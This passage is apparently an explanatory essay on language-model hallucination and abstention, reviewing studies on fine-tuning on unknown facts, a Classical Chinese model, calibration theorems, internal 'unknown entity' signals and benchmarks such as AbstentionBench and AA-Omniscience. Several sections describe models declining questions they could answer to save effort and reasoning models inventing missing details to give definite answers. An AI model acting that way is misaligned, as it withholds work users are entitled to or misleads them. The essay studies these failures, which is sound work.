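The first two views both call for the model itself to say "I don't know", but they differ on whether text can teach it when to do so. The difficulty is that a model has to report its own ignorance, while a corpus records only other people's. Someone who writes on a forum that she doesn't know when the town's bridge opened is telling the truth about herself. A model trained on her post may also have been trained on fifty newspaper articles that give the date, or on none. Unlike "The bridge opened in 1932", which stays true whoever repeats it, her "I don't know" can become false when the model says it.

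### Copying someone who knows different things

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the best-known version of this argument in a 2023 talk. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, he described fine-tuning as learning a function that operates on facts the model already has. For example, a training question might ask for the genre of *Star Wars*. If the model has learned that it is science fiction, copying the answer teaches it to report what it has learned. But if a question asks for the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and the model has never seen that title, copying the answer "Solo" teaches it to produce titles it hasn't learned.

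The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2023) set out the argument in April of that year. Memorizing the answer "Solo" does a model little harm, but developers want it to generalize, and from examples like this one it learns to make things up. A model trained on another model's replies may also make the opposite error and decline questions it could have answered.

*behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, a post from the time of GPT-3, puts the problem in terms of probability. Let h be something the writer knows and the model doesn't, and let x be the text. A model that imitates the writer as well as possible gives the text the probability

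P(x) = Σ P(x | h) P(h),

where the sum runs over every value h could have. Drawing text from this distribution is the same as guessing h and then writing as if the guess were known to be true. For example, suppose that a writer knows a woman was born in May and says so plainly. If all twelve months seem equally likely to the model, its best imitation is to pick one at random and state it just as plainly, and it will be wrong 11 times out of 12. Hedging wouldn't reduce its loss, because the writer didn't hedge.

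If the argument is right, removing what a model doesn't know from its training examples should reduce its confabulations, even though this adds no facts. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stick to What You Know*, using the base version of Qwen3-4B, which has had pretraining but no later training. They started with 3,468 requests with answers written by volunteers. GPT-5-mini split the answers into claims and wrote five questions about each claim that depended on factual knowledge. The base model answered each question twice. A claim counted as known if at least two questions drew a supporting answer and no more than two drew a contradicting one. GPT-5-mini then rewrote the answers without the unknown claims, which were about a fifth of those tested.

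After fine-tuning, the researchers asked for biographies of 500 people and checked each claim against Wikipedia. The last column follows from their percentages.

| Training examples | Biographies declined | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 |
| Unknown claims removed | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 |

Unsupported claims fell by more than three quarters, and supported ones by half. Almost all the refusals concerned subjects about whom the ordinarily trained model had made things up. GPT-5-mini could also replace an answer with a refusal when too little of the answer remained, so the training examples included some refusals, and copying them may explain part of the increase. But Becker and colleagues report that the effect on confabulation also appeared when they varied only the share of known claims in otherwise identical examples.

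They also tested an older method, FLAME, in which the base model writes the training answers itself, which should keep them within its knowledge. Only 34% of the resulting claims were supported, compared with 36% after ordinary fine-tuning. A base model's text includes its guesses and false beliefs, so training on it unchecked doesn't solve the problem.

Another recent experiment weakens older evidence for Schulman's argument. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning on unknown facts did damage by teaching the model a habit of answering without knowledge. Such a habit should develop whatever the unknown facts are about. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) compares invented facts about plausible names, such as a city called "Bergadena", with ones about random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb42". The plausible names made the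 model forget real facts, and the damage grew sharply with their number. The codes did almost no damage, even with a million new facts. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the main cause is interference, in which learning about Bergadena disturbs what the model has stored about similar names, such as Milan.

This explains much of the damage that Gekhman and colleagues measured, but it doesn't refute Schulman. Both experiments count an answer as a hallucination only if the model answered the question correctly before fine-tuning, whereas his argument is mainly about questions the model could never answer. A model might also learn to invent answers about random codes without doing the same for names. Becker and colleagues' biographies are closer to what Schulman had in mind, and they support his argument.

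### A model trained only on Classical Chinese

Schulman was talking about fine-tuning, but the same doubt applies to pretraining. A model trained on a corpus rich in admissions of ignorance may not learn to make them when it lacks knowledge itself. In April 2026, researchers at the company Eaglewood Japan reported a test of this in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*. They trained a model with 318 million parameters from scratch on 1.56 billion tokens of Classical Chinese, the written language of Chinese scholars and officials until the early twentieth century. The corpus contained histories, Confucian and Buddhist works, medical texts and more than 345,000 poems, with no English letters or Arabic numerals. The model had no later training, so any admissions of ignorance it produced came from what it learned from these texts.

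The researchers wrote three groups of 92 historical prompts to see whether the model could tell real events from invented ones. One group described real events, such as the general Huo Qubing marching out from Longxi. Another described invented events, such as an emperor sending an army to conquer the Arab Empire. The third added an invented detail to a real event. In one of these prompts, the poet Su Shi passes the imperial examination, as he did in 1057, and presents the art of flying.

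They then measured the model's perplexity, the exponential of its average loss per token, on each prompt. A perplexity of 31 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if choosing among 31 equally likely tokens. The averages were 31.3 for real events, 74.7 for invented ones and 132.8 for the mixed group. Perplexity was 2.39 times as high for invented events as for real ones, a difference far too large to be chance.

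The researchers interpret this as factual knowledge, since the complete real prompts appeared at most once in the corpus. But parts of them were much more common. The phrase about Huo Qubing appeared 40 times, while the one about conquering the Arabs never appeared. The ratio therefore partly measures how familiar the wording is, which is useful but not the same as knowing the answer.

The model's expressions of ignorance didn't follow this signal. The researchers sampled 30 to 50 continuations of each question and counted phrases such as "do not know" and "have not heard". These phrases appeared more often in replies to familiar kinds of question (8.3%) than in replies to unfamiliar ones (3.5%). When asked what the internet is, the model wrote about manufacturing in the style of Qing-dynasty official prose.

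A polite convention explains the reversal. In the old texts, an official answering the emperor often begins with "this foolish minister does not know", then gives a detailed and confident answer. The model learned to use such phrases in similar exchanges. A question about bitcoin resembles nothing in the corpus, so the model had no polite opening to reproduce. Training on more of these texts would presumably have made the model more polite without making it more honest about what it didn't know.

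The researchers ran similar tests on GPT-2, a family of English models trained on web pages, and on Japanese models from the company rinna, trained on Wikipedia and other web text.

| Model | Parameters | Perplexity, invented ÷ real | Doubt on familiar questions | Doubt on unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 318 million | 2.39 | 8.3% | 3.5% |
| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | 1.70 | 5.0% | 3.7% |
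| GPT-2 Medium | 355 million | 2.09 | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 2.47 | 5.7% | 4.2% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.56 billion | 2.51 | 2.7% | 4.7% |
| rinna Small | 110 million | 0.55 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| rinna Medium | 336 million | 0.78 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| rinna 1B | 1.3 billion | 1.57 | 0.7% | 0.0% |

The larger models were better at telling real events from invented ones, but none expressed significantly more doubt on unfamiliar questions. GPT-2 XL continued "The population of Mars is approximately" with "6.6 billion people". The Japanese models rarely expressed doubt, which the researchers attribute to the encyclopedic style of Wikipedia.

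This evidence is weak in several ways. The Chinese percentages are averages over seven snapshots of a single training run, which are not independent, and the researchers call the reversal only suggestive. Counting set phrases misses doubt expressed in other words. The test of doubt used only 30 questions for GPT-2 and 10 for the Japanese models, too few to rule out a modest difference. GPT-2 XL did express more doubt on unfamiliar questions, but chance could easily explain that. All eight models are also tiny by current standards. The paper concludes that admitting ignorance never emerges from language modelling alone, but models this small can't establish that. The results do show that a corpus can contain many professions of ignorance without teaching a model to recognise what it doesn't know.

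### Why error-free text still leads to errors

The theorem of Kalai and colleagues applies to base models of any size. They assume a corpus without a single false statement and compare writing with an easier task, judging whether a statement is valid. In this test, half the statements come from the corpus and half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can take the test. Its verdict is "valid" if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If m is the share of verdicts that are wrong, then

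share of errors in what the model writes ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures calibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it classifies as valid and how often those statements occur in the text.

For example, a model might fail to learn one person's birthday even though the text always gives it correctly. There are 364 wrong dates and one right one. If the model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, it classifies every date as invalid. This is correct for all the wrong dates but not for the true date, which makes up half the test, so m is ½. No date passes the threshold, so δ is 0. By the formula, at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, of the dates the model writes will be wrong. The model actually writes a wrong date 364 times in 365.

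Pretraining tends to keep δ and other calibration errors small, because otherwise rescaling the probabilities would reduce the loss. A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, but it must have a large δ, because the text doesn't answer every question that way. Errors therefore result from fitting the text well. Kalai and colleagues stress that errors are inevitable only for base models. A program could answer what it can with a database of answers and a calculator, say "I don't know" to everything else, and never be wrong.

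### Facts that appear once

For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the theorem also indicates how many errors to expect. It uses the singleton rate s, which is the number of questions the training text answers exactly once divided by the number of training examples N. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has logged 100 birds and 20 of them are the only ones of their species in her log, the chance that her next bird will be a new species is about 20%. Similarly, the number of birthdays that appear once in the training text indicates how many people's birthdays don't appear at all.

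With at least 99% probability, the model's error rate is no lower than

s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

If a corpus contains 100 million statements about birthdays, and 20 million of them give a birthday that appears nowhere else, then s is 20%. The second term subtracts 0.5 percentage points and the third 1.5, so a perfectly calibrated base model would give a wrong date at least 18% of the time. With only a million statements in the same proportions, the guarantee falls below 8%, because the allowance for chance is larger. The limit is close to the best possible, since Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated method whose error rate is about s.

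The theorem allows for abstention. It assumes that writers give the right answer to each question with some probability and otherwise write "I don't know", which counts as valid whether or not it is true of the speaker. A model that said it didn't know Einstein's birthday would therefore make no error, however often it had seen the date. Admissions also don't count towards the singleton rate's numerator, so a birthday that the text gives once still counts as a single occurrence even if ten other writers say they don't know it.

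More admissions of ignorance in a corpus would change the number of errors a model makes, but wouldn't necessarily make it better at distinguishing questions it can answer from those it can't. Suppose the model remembers every birthday it has seen, and 80 of 100 questions concern people in the corpus. Without any admissions in the text, a well-fitted model gets 80 right and 20 wrong. If the corpus then gains one "I don't know" for every answer, spread evenly over all the people, the singleton rate halves to 10%, since N doubles and the number of singletons stays the same. Like the writers, the model now declines half of all questions, so it gets 40 right and 10 wrong. It makes half as many errors, but its risk is still 20%, and it declines 40 questions it could have answered correctly. Kang and colleagues saw a similar failure when they attached "I don't know" to training questions at random.

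The result would be much better if writers admitted ignorance only about the people whose birthdays never appear. The model could then get 80 right and decline the other 20, provided it could tell the two groups apart. This is consistent with the theorem, because the rate of admissions can differ from question to question. But the people adding the text would need to know which facts the model would lack. Counting mentions in the corpus would help, though a model may not retain a fact that appears only once or twice, and nobody can list every missing fact. Repeating known facts in more documents would also reduce the singleton rate, but new documents usually contain new facts that appear only once.

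A model also needs examples of errors marked as errors, which true statements don't provide. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) prove in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that a detector that sees only true statements can't, in general, work out whether a model produces false ones. For example, statements might be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, with all of them true in one possible world and only those up to some limit true in each of the others. A detector that has seen the first thousand can't tell whether the limit is a thousand or there is no limit. If it also sees statements marked false, it will eventually find the limit, and Karbasi and colleagues prove that such labels make detection possible for every countable collection of worlds.

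The result concerns the worst case, after unlimited examples, and an imperfect detector can still be useful. The labelled errors also needn't be the model's own, so the proof supports marking false statements as false but doesn't show that a developer has to test the particular model. Abstention does require that testing, because it depends on what the particular model knows.

### A signal the model already carries

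A base model may already contain information about its own gaps that its replies don't reflect. The perplexity results suggest this, and experiments on the internal activity of larger models give stronger evidence. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied Google's Gemma 2 models with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many components, each active on a limited range of inputs. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

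Across all four subjects, one component was active mainly on known names and another mainly on unknown ones. The second was active on "Turquoise Submarine", presented as a Beatles song, and on Wilson Brown, a basketball player the researchers had made up. It was also active more often on songs released after the models' training data ended.

Ferrando and colleagues then asked the smaller chat model 100 questions about unknown names. When they amplified the unknown-name component, the model declined almost all of them. When they removed the component's influence from the model's weights, it declined far fewer than usual. Amplifying the component could also make the model decline a question about a famous player. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1.

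They had found these components in the base model, before any chat training, so chat training seems to have connected an existing signal to a new reply. This fits the Chinese result, in which information about unfamiliar events was present but did not affect what the model wrote about its ignorance.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked which sport is played by Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to the model. The model answered "pickleball" when simply continuing text, but as an assistant it apologized and wrote that it couldn't find a sports figure by that name. A group of components associated with being unable to answer is active by default when the text is formatted as a user's request to an assistant. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known answer" components that switch this group off, allowing the model to answer.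 When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" components for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess.

The mechanism can fail when the model recognizes a name but lacks the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. The components for a known name were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less familiar researcher, it replied that it couldn't name one. The account is also incomplete, since activating the "unknown name" components didn't make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan, and the interventions had to be much stronger than the components' normal activity.

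*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites this case as an example of a model answering questions about its own knowledge without introspection. A separate circuit estimates what the model is likely to know, as a librarian might guess from a title whether the library owns a book. *Predicting Training Exposure and Response Reliability in a Small Language Model* (2026) also distinguishes between having knowledge, being aware of it and answering correctly. It cites a 2026 study by Cencerrado and colleagues in which a simple probe predicted from the question alone whether the model's answer would be correct.

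The model therefore has some usable information before it writes a word, but this may not be a general indicator of truth. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) recommends testing such detectors on data other than the data used to build them. It reports finding no detector based purely on internal activity that had gone through the paper's full set of checks.

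### What more text could supply

More text about other people's ignorance could make "I don't know" a more familiar reply, and teach a model to decline when the question itself shows that it can't answer. For example, a model can infer from text about elections and the future that nobody knows who will be president of Russia in 2080. Documents about language models could also teach it that models seldom know the birthdays of private individuals or what happened last week. In such cases, a model can apply a general fact to itself without any record of its own mistakes.

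People's admissions of ignorance probably contain some information about a model's own gaps. Facts that few people know are often facts that few people write about, so a model that copied human ignorance should do better than one that declined at random, though how much better is uncertain. Cheng and colleagues' chatbot declined more questions it could answer when it learned from other models' failures than when it learned from its own. Human ignorance is likely to be an even poorer match for a model's, since a large model has seen far more facts than any one writer, including many that most people would say they don't know.

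Text can't show whether a particular model has retained a particular fact. The name Karpathy was familiar, and nothing in the question indicated that the model would get his papers wrong. Someone has to ask the model, compare its answer with the right one, and use the result in training. The second view has the better argument on this point, but Schulman's remedy is narrower than necessary. According to The Decoder, he said that examples can teach a model how to express doubt, but reinforcement learning has to teach it when to express it. Ordinary fine-tuning on a model's own relabelled failures also teaches it when to express doubt. Goldberg avoids the conflict by counting any method with an external score as reinforcement learning, and relabelling is arguably such a method.

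If the model already has a signal for unfamiliar names, the feedback may only need to connect that signal to the reply. That could be why a few thousand relabelled questions changed the older models' behaviour so markedly. Training mostly on questions about obscure names would strengthen this connection but would not correct the Karpathy error. To correct that, developers would also need to train on the model's answers about obscure details of famous people's lives.

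## How to tell an honest "I don't know" from avoided effort

A model that has learned to say "I don't know" may also say it when it could have found the answer with more work. Survey researchers have the same worry about people who tick "don't know" to save effort. A language model doesn't get tired, but it can write anywhere from a few words to many thousands of words of reasoning before it answers, and training can reward it for writing less.

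Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and declining earns 0. After 3,000 tokens of reasoning, a model has a 60% chance of solving a maths problem, so an attempt is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average. If the developers also deduct 0.1 points per 1,000 tokens to keep replies short, the attempt is worth −0.1, and training will favour an immediate "I don't know". The user then gets a refusal on a problem the model would usually have solved. "I don't know" would also be misleading, since "I haven't worked it out" is closer to the truth.

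### What would count as honest abstention

A model that abstains honestly does so more often on questions it is less likely to get right, as the threshold rule requires. To check this, a researcher can make the model answer every question several times, group the questions by how often it gets them right, and compare how often it declines in each group when allowed to. If it declines 40% of the questions it always gets right and 40% of those it never gets right, its abstentions are unrelated to whether it can answer correctly.

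An honest "I don't know" also stays the same when the question is reworded. "When was Adam Kalai born?" and "What is Adam Kalai's date of birth?" ask for the same fact, so a model that answers one and declines the other is reacting to the wording. Llama-3.1 fails this test badly, hedging ten times as often in Arabic as in English on questions it couldn't answer. An instruction to be more careful, however, may properly change the decision because it changes the threshold for answering.

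Finally, when an "I don't know" is honest, neither more effort nor a push to guess would have reliably produced the answer. If the model is forced to answer the questions it declined, it should be right less often than the threshold requires. Some of its answers may still be right by chance, since a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time.

When Kalai and colleagues pushed GPT-5-mini to guess, roughly 9% of the extra answers were right. Two different models could produce that average. One has a 9% chance of being right on every question it declines, so declining them all was sensible. The other reliably gives the right answer to one declined question in eleven when pushed, so one abstention in eleven was unnecessary. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to collect ten guesses at each declined question and see whether the right ones cluster on the same questions.

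### Right answers behind "unsure"

In *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (December 2024), Tao, Wang and colleagues looked for answers that models had held back. They tested nine open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on questions about films, books, and general facts from DBpedia (a database drawn from Wikipedia). The prompt told the model to say "unsure" if it didn't know, and included an example of that reply to a question about the capital of an invented country. On DBpedia, more than half of Llama-3-8B's replies were "unsure", blank or broken.

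The researchers then tried to stop the models from answering "unsure". Their program took the model's most likely first tokens for the reply and removed any that began "unsure", were blank or very short, or were common function words. It added the most likely remaining token to the prompt, and the model continued from there. The table shows results for six of the models on the 10% of DBpedia subjects that occur most often.

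| Model | Right, "unsure" allowed | Right, "unsure" blocked | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 11.2% | 23.0% | 11.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1% | 15.6% | 7.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.9% | 9.3% | 5.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 9.8% | 13.6% | 3.8 |
| Qwen2-72B | 17.3% | 20.1% | 2.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 16.5% | 16.7% | 0.2 |

Llama-3-70B's accuracy doubled, while Mistral's barely changed. The larger Llama 3 model gained more than the smaller one, but the larger Qwen model gained less, so size doesn't explain the pattern. Even on the least common DBpedia subjects, Llama-3-70B's accuracy rose from 6.0% to 12.7%.

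These gains are shares of all questions, not of the "unsure" replies. Since more than half of Llama-3-8B's replies were uninformative, a gain of 3.8 points means the method could recover an answer in fewer than 8% of those replies. For Llama-3-70B the figure must be at least 13%, because at most 89 of its 100 replies could have been uninformative initially.

Tao and colleagues don't report how many new wrong answers came with the right ones. If 50 of every 100 replies from Llama-3-70B were uninformative, blocking them would have added about 12 right answers and up to 38 wrong ones, so on average the model would have been sensible to decline. Some of the recovered answers may also be lucky guesses at a common answer. The researchers describe the method as a way to analyse models, not something to deploy.

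They also claim more broadly that models store far more than they express, and support this with a looser measure. It counts an answer as stored if any of the 100 likeliest tokens shares three consecutive letters with it. By this measure, Llama-3-8B had stored 90.5% of the answers about the most common subjects and 87.1% of those about the rarest. But one of 100 tokens can easily match three letters by chance. The near-equal scores suggest that many matches were accidental, since the model's accuracy fell by almost half from the most common subjects to the rarest.

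People who said "don't know" in a knowledge survey and then gave their best guess did no better than chance, so Llama-3-70B, at least, seems to have withheld more than they did. The 9% for GPT-5-mini, a newer model, is in the same range as the estimates for the two Llama 3 models.

### When more effort brings a wrong answer

Effort can also work in the opposite direction. When a question has no answer as asked, more thought should help a careful reader to notice. AbstentionBench, which Kirichenko and colleagues built to test abstention in general, includes many such questions. They reviewed 82 existing datasets, kept 17, and made three more by deleting everything before the final question in a set of maths and science problems. The questions to decline are of six kinds:

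- nobody knows the answer
- the question rests on a false premise
- the answer may have changed since the model's training
- the answer depends on personal views or experience
- the context lacks a detail needed for the answer
- the user's intention is unclear

The main score is recall, the share of these questions on which the model abstains.

To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the chat models they were built from. The reasoning models were s1.1, which is based on Qwen 2.5 32B, and a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Recall fell by 24% on average, and it fell even on maths and science questions, where reasoning training had improved accuracy.

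s1.1 solved more of the solvable problems when it could reason for longer before answering, with limits ranging from 512 to 4,096 tokens. Its recall stayed about the same on school maths problems with the details removed, and fell on another set of unanswerable maths problems. Results were mixed for OpenAI's o1, whose reasoning effort users can only set in broad steps.

The models often made up the missing details and then solved the resulting problem. Their reasoning contained more expressions of doubt than the answers of ordinary chat models, but their final answers were still definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) describes a similar gap, in which reasoning models register internally that a problem can't be solved but fail to abstain. This is nearly the reverse of satisficing, because the models kept working and gave an answer that the question didn't support.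 More work may well produce an answer whether or not it is correct, so a test of effort has to check that the answer is correct.

The reward seems to be part of the cause. Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, a model whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. Fine-tuning on examples and training on human preferences mostly raised recall, except on questions with missing context. Training with verifiable rewards then lowered it. The researchers suspect that rewarding definite, checkable answers teaches a model to give definite answers everywhere. This extends the argument about guessing to questions that have no answer.

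The models also rarely declined benchmark questions that had a proper answer. This is some evidence against avoided effort, but not much evidence about gaps in factual knowledge, which most of the benchmark doesn't test. A system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) describing when to abstain raised recall in both ordinary and reasoning models, and hardly any of the extra abstentions were mistakes. The models could evidently recognise more of the questions they should decline than they declined without the prompt. All of the models date from 2024 or early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to the leading models of late 2026.

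### How AA-Omniscience scores a model

The more recent *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests the gaps in knowledge that AbstentionBench mostly leaves out. The original version had 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources, covering 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. The current version has 3,000 questions, and models answer them without tools such as web search.

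The benchmark's net score is the number of right answers minus wrong ones per 100 questions, so it ranges from −100 to 100. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model doesn't get right, including those it answers only partly. When the benchmark came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

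The hallucination rate excludes right answers, so a model can have the highest accuracy and still have a high hallucination rate. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Claude Fable 5.1, which then had the highest accuracy on record, with its predecessor. The numbers of wrong answers and the net scores below are calculated from the published accuracy and hallucination rates.

| Out of 100 questions | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
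|---|---|---|
| Right | 65.4 | 67.2 |
| Wrong | 22.0 | 23.8 |
| Partly answered or declined | 12.6 | 9.0 |
| Hallucination rate | 63.6% | 72.6% |
| Net score | 43.4 | 43.4 |

The newer model attempted more questions and got 1.8 more right and 1.8 more wrong. Its net score didn't change, because a wrong answer subtracts as much as a right one adds. Its hallucination rate rose by 9 points, partly because it gave more wrong answers and partly because the rate divides those by the number of questions it didn't answer correctly, which fell.

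A high hallucination rate doesn't prove that a model answers despite low confidence. Artificial Analysis describes the rate as measuring how often a model answers wrongly when it should have declined, but some wrong answers were reasonable to give. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on each of 80 questions and a 10% chance on each of another 20. If its confidence matches these chances and it follows the threshold rule for a penalty of 1, it answers the 80 and declines the 20. On average it gets 72 right and 8 wrong. Its hallucination rate is then 8 out of the 28 questions it didn't get right, or 29%, even though every decision was the best one under that penalty.

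### The leading models in December 2026

Artificial Analysis reports an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67 for Claude Fable 5.2, both the highest. So out of every 100 questions, there are 21 that the model doesn't get right, and it answers about 12 of those incorrectly, which is a hallucination rate of about 57%. The published figures are rounded, so the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%. Of the questions it answers outright, it gets about 13% wrong.

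Neither Carbon nor Argon, the two versions of Gemini 4 with a hallucination rate of only 4%, has one of the three highest net scores, the lowest of which is 64. Carbon gives so few wrong answers that an accuracy much above 66% would put it in that group, so it must get at least 13 fewer questions right per 100 than Fable 5.2. If Carbon's accuracy were 60%, it would give fewer than 2 wrong answers per 100 and have a net score of about 58. Fable 5.2 would then be the better choice unless a wrong answer did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a right one did good. This comparison is slightly unfair to Fable 5.2, which might also give very few wrong answers if a selector limited it to answering as many questions as Carbon does.

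The three best net scores all come from Fable 5.2 at different effort settings, which allows a small test for avoided effort.

| Effort setting | Right | Net score | Wrong (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 77% | 64 | 13% |
| Extra high | 78% | 65 | 13% |
| Maximum | 79% | 67 | 12% |

At the high setting, the model missed 23 of every 100 questions, and at the maximum setting it got about 2 of those right. Some of these may have been wrong answers that it corrected, so extra effort probably turned even fewer abstentions into right answers. Such a small gain is to be expected on short factual questions. The low and medium settings would be a better place to look for avoided effort. Carbon's 4%, for instance, came from a run at medium effort. Running it again at a higher setting could show whether it correctly answers some of the questions it declined.

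AA-Omniscience also affects models' overall ranking in Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, an average of nine tests. The index gives accuracy on the benchmark a weight of 10% and freedom from hallucination (100% minus the hallucination rate) a weight of 5%. This penalizes guessing, as Kalai and colleagues wanted the main benchmarks to do, but it can also lower the score of a very accurate model when it answers one more question correctly. A model with 79 right answers, 12 wrong answers and 9 abstentions out of 100 questions gets about 10.04 points from the two parts. If it turned one abstention into a right answer, its accuracy would rise to 80%, but its hallucination rate would also rise, from 12/21 to 12/20, and the total would fall to 10.00. A developer who trained a model to do well on this index would have a slight incentive to make it decline questions it can answer.

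### Longer conversations

AA-Omniscience consists of isolated questions, but people often have long conversations with chatbots, in which a mistake in one reply can affect the next. *HalluHard* (2026) tests this with 950 conversations on law, medicine, research and coding. The model has to cite sources for its claims, and a judging program then finds the sources on the web, reads them in full and checks whether they support them.

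Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in more than 30% of cases when it could search the web and in about 60% when it couldn't. The reasoning version of GPT-5.2 also hallucinated in about 30% of cases with search. These figures aren't comparable with hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience, which exclude questions the model answered correctly.

Search roughly halved the rate for Opus 4.5, as expected if many of the errors came from missing knowledge. The remaining errors are harder to explain that way, because the model could have looked for a source and said so if it found none. They may be closer to avoided effort than most wrong answers to trivia questions, since checking a citation takes more work than inventing one. But the rates alone don't show how often the model failed to look, misread what it found, or had no source to find. Both models are also about a year old, and their successors know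 much more.

### Does greater capability bring honest abstention?

The problem might solve itself as models improve. Clearly, a model that knows more has fewer gaps to fill. Fable 5.2 gives about half as many wrong answers as Fable 5.1 did, even though it was tested on a harder version of the benchmark. The larger models that Kadavath and colleagues tested were also better at judging their own answers.

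A model that knows more isn't necessarily better at declining questions it can't answer. Kirichenko and colleagues found almost no difference between Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters in average recall for declining such questions. More accurate models were better at declining maths problems with missing details, but worse at declining questions about events after their training. On AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis (2026) observed a strong relationship between accuracy and size in open-weight models. Yet LFM3-1.7B, with 1.7 billion parameters, had the third-lowest hallucination rate, which suggests that a low rate depends on more than how much a model knows.

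Comparisons between successive models from the same company point the same way:

- From Claude Fable 5 to 5.1, accuracy rose by about 2 points and the hallucination rate got worse by 9.
- From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, accuracy rose by 4 points and the rate nearly halved, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).
- From Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro, the rate fell by 38 points, as The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported, while accuracy on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard went from 56% to 55%.

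The two Gemini models are the most informative pair because their accuracy is so similar. The newer one gave about 16 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions and only one fewer right answer. Greater knowledge can't explain this, so Google must have changed something that affects when the model answers, most likely in its later training, though we can't tell what from the scores. A more capable model therefore needs to abstain on fewer questions, but its capability doesn't determine whether it abstains on them.

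None of these scores shows whether the abstentions are honest. A drop in the hallucination rate with steady accuracy is encouraging, because a model that had started declining at random would also have lost correct answers. But accuracy could also stay steady if the model learned some new facts and started withholding others. Telling these cases apart requires making the same model guess several times at every question it declined.

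The effect of rewording needs a separate test, because Artificial Analysis asks a model each AA-Omniscience question only once, and its scores can't show whether the model would have declined the same question in other words. Testing the effect of effort would require breaking down the published totals at each setting by question, to show which abstentions turned into right answers and which into wrong ones. *HalluHard*'s conversations would need a record of what the model searched for before it made each unsupported claim.

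Fable 5.2 declines or only partly answers about 9% of the 3,000 questions, so forcing ten guesses at each of these would take about 2,700 replies, fewer than one run of the benchmark. A model that declined half the questions would need about 15,000.
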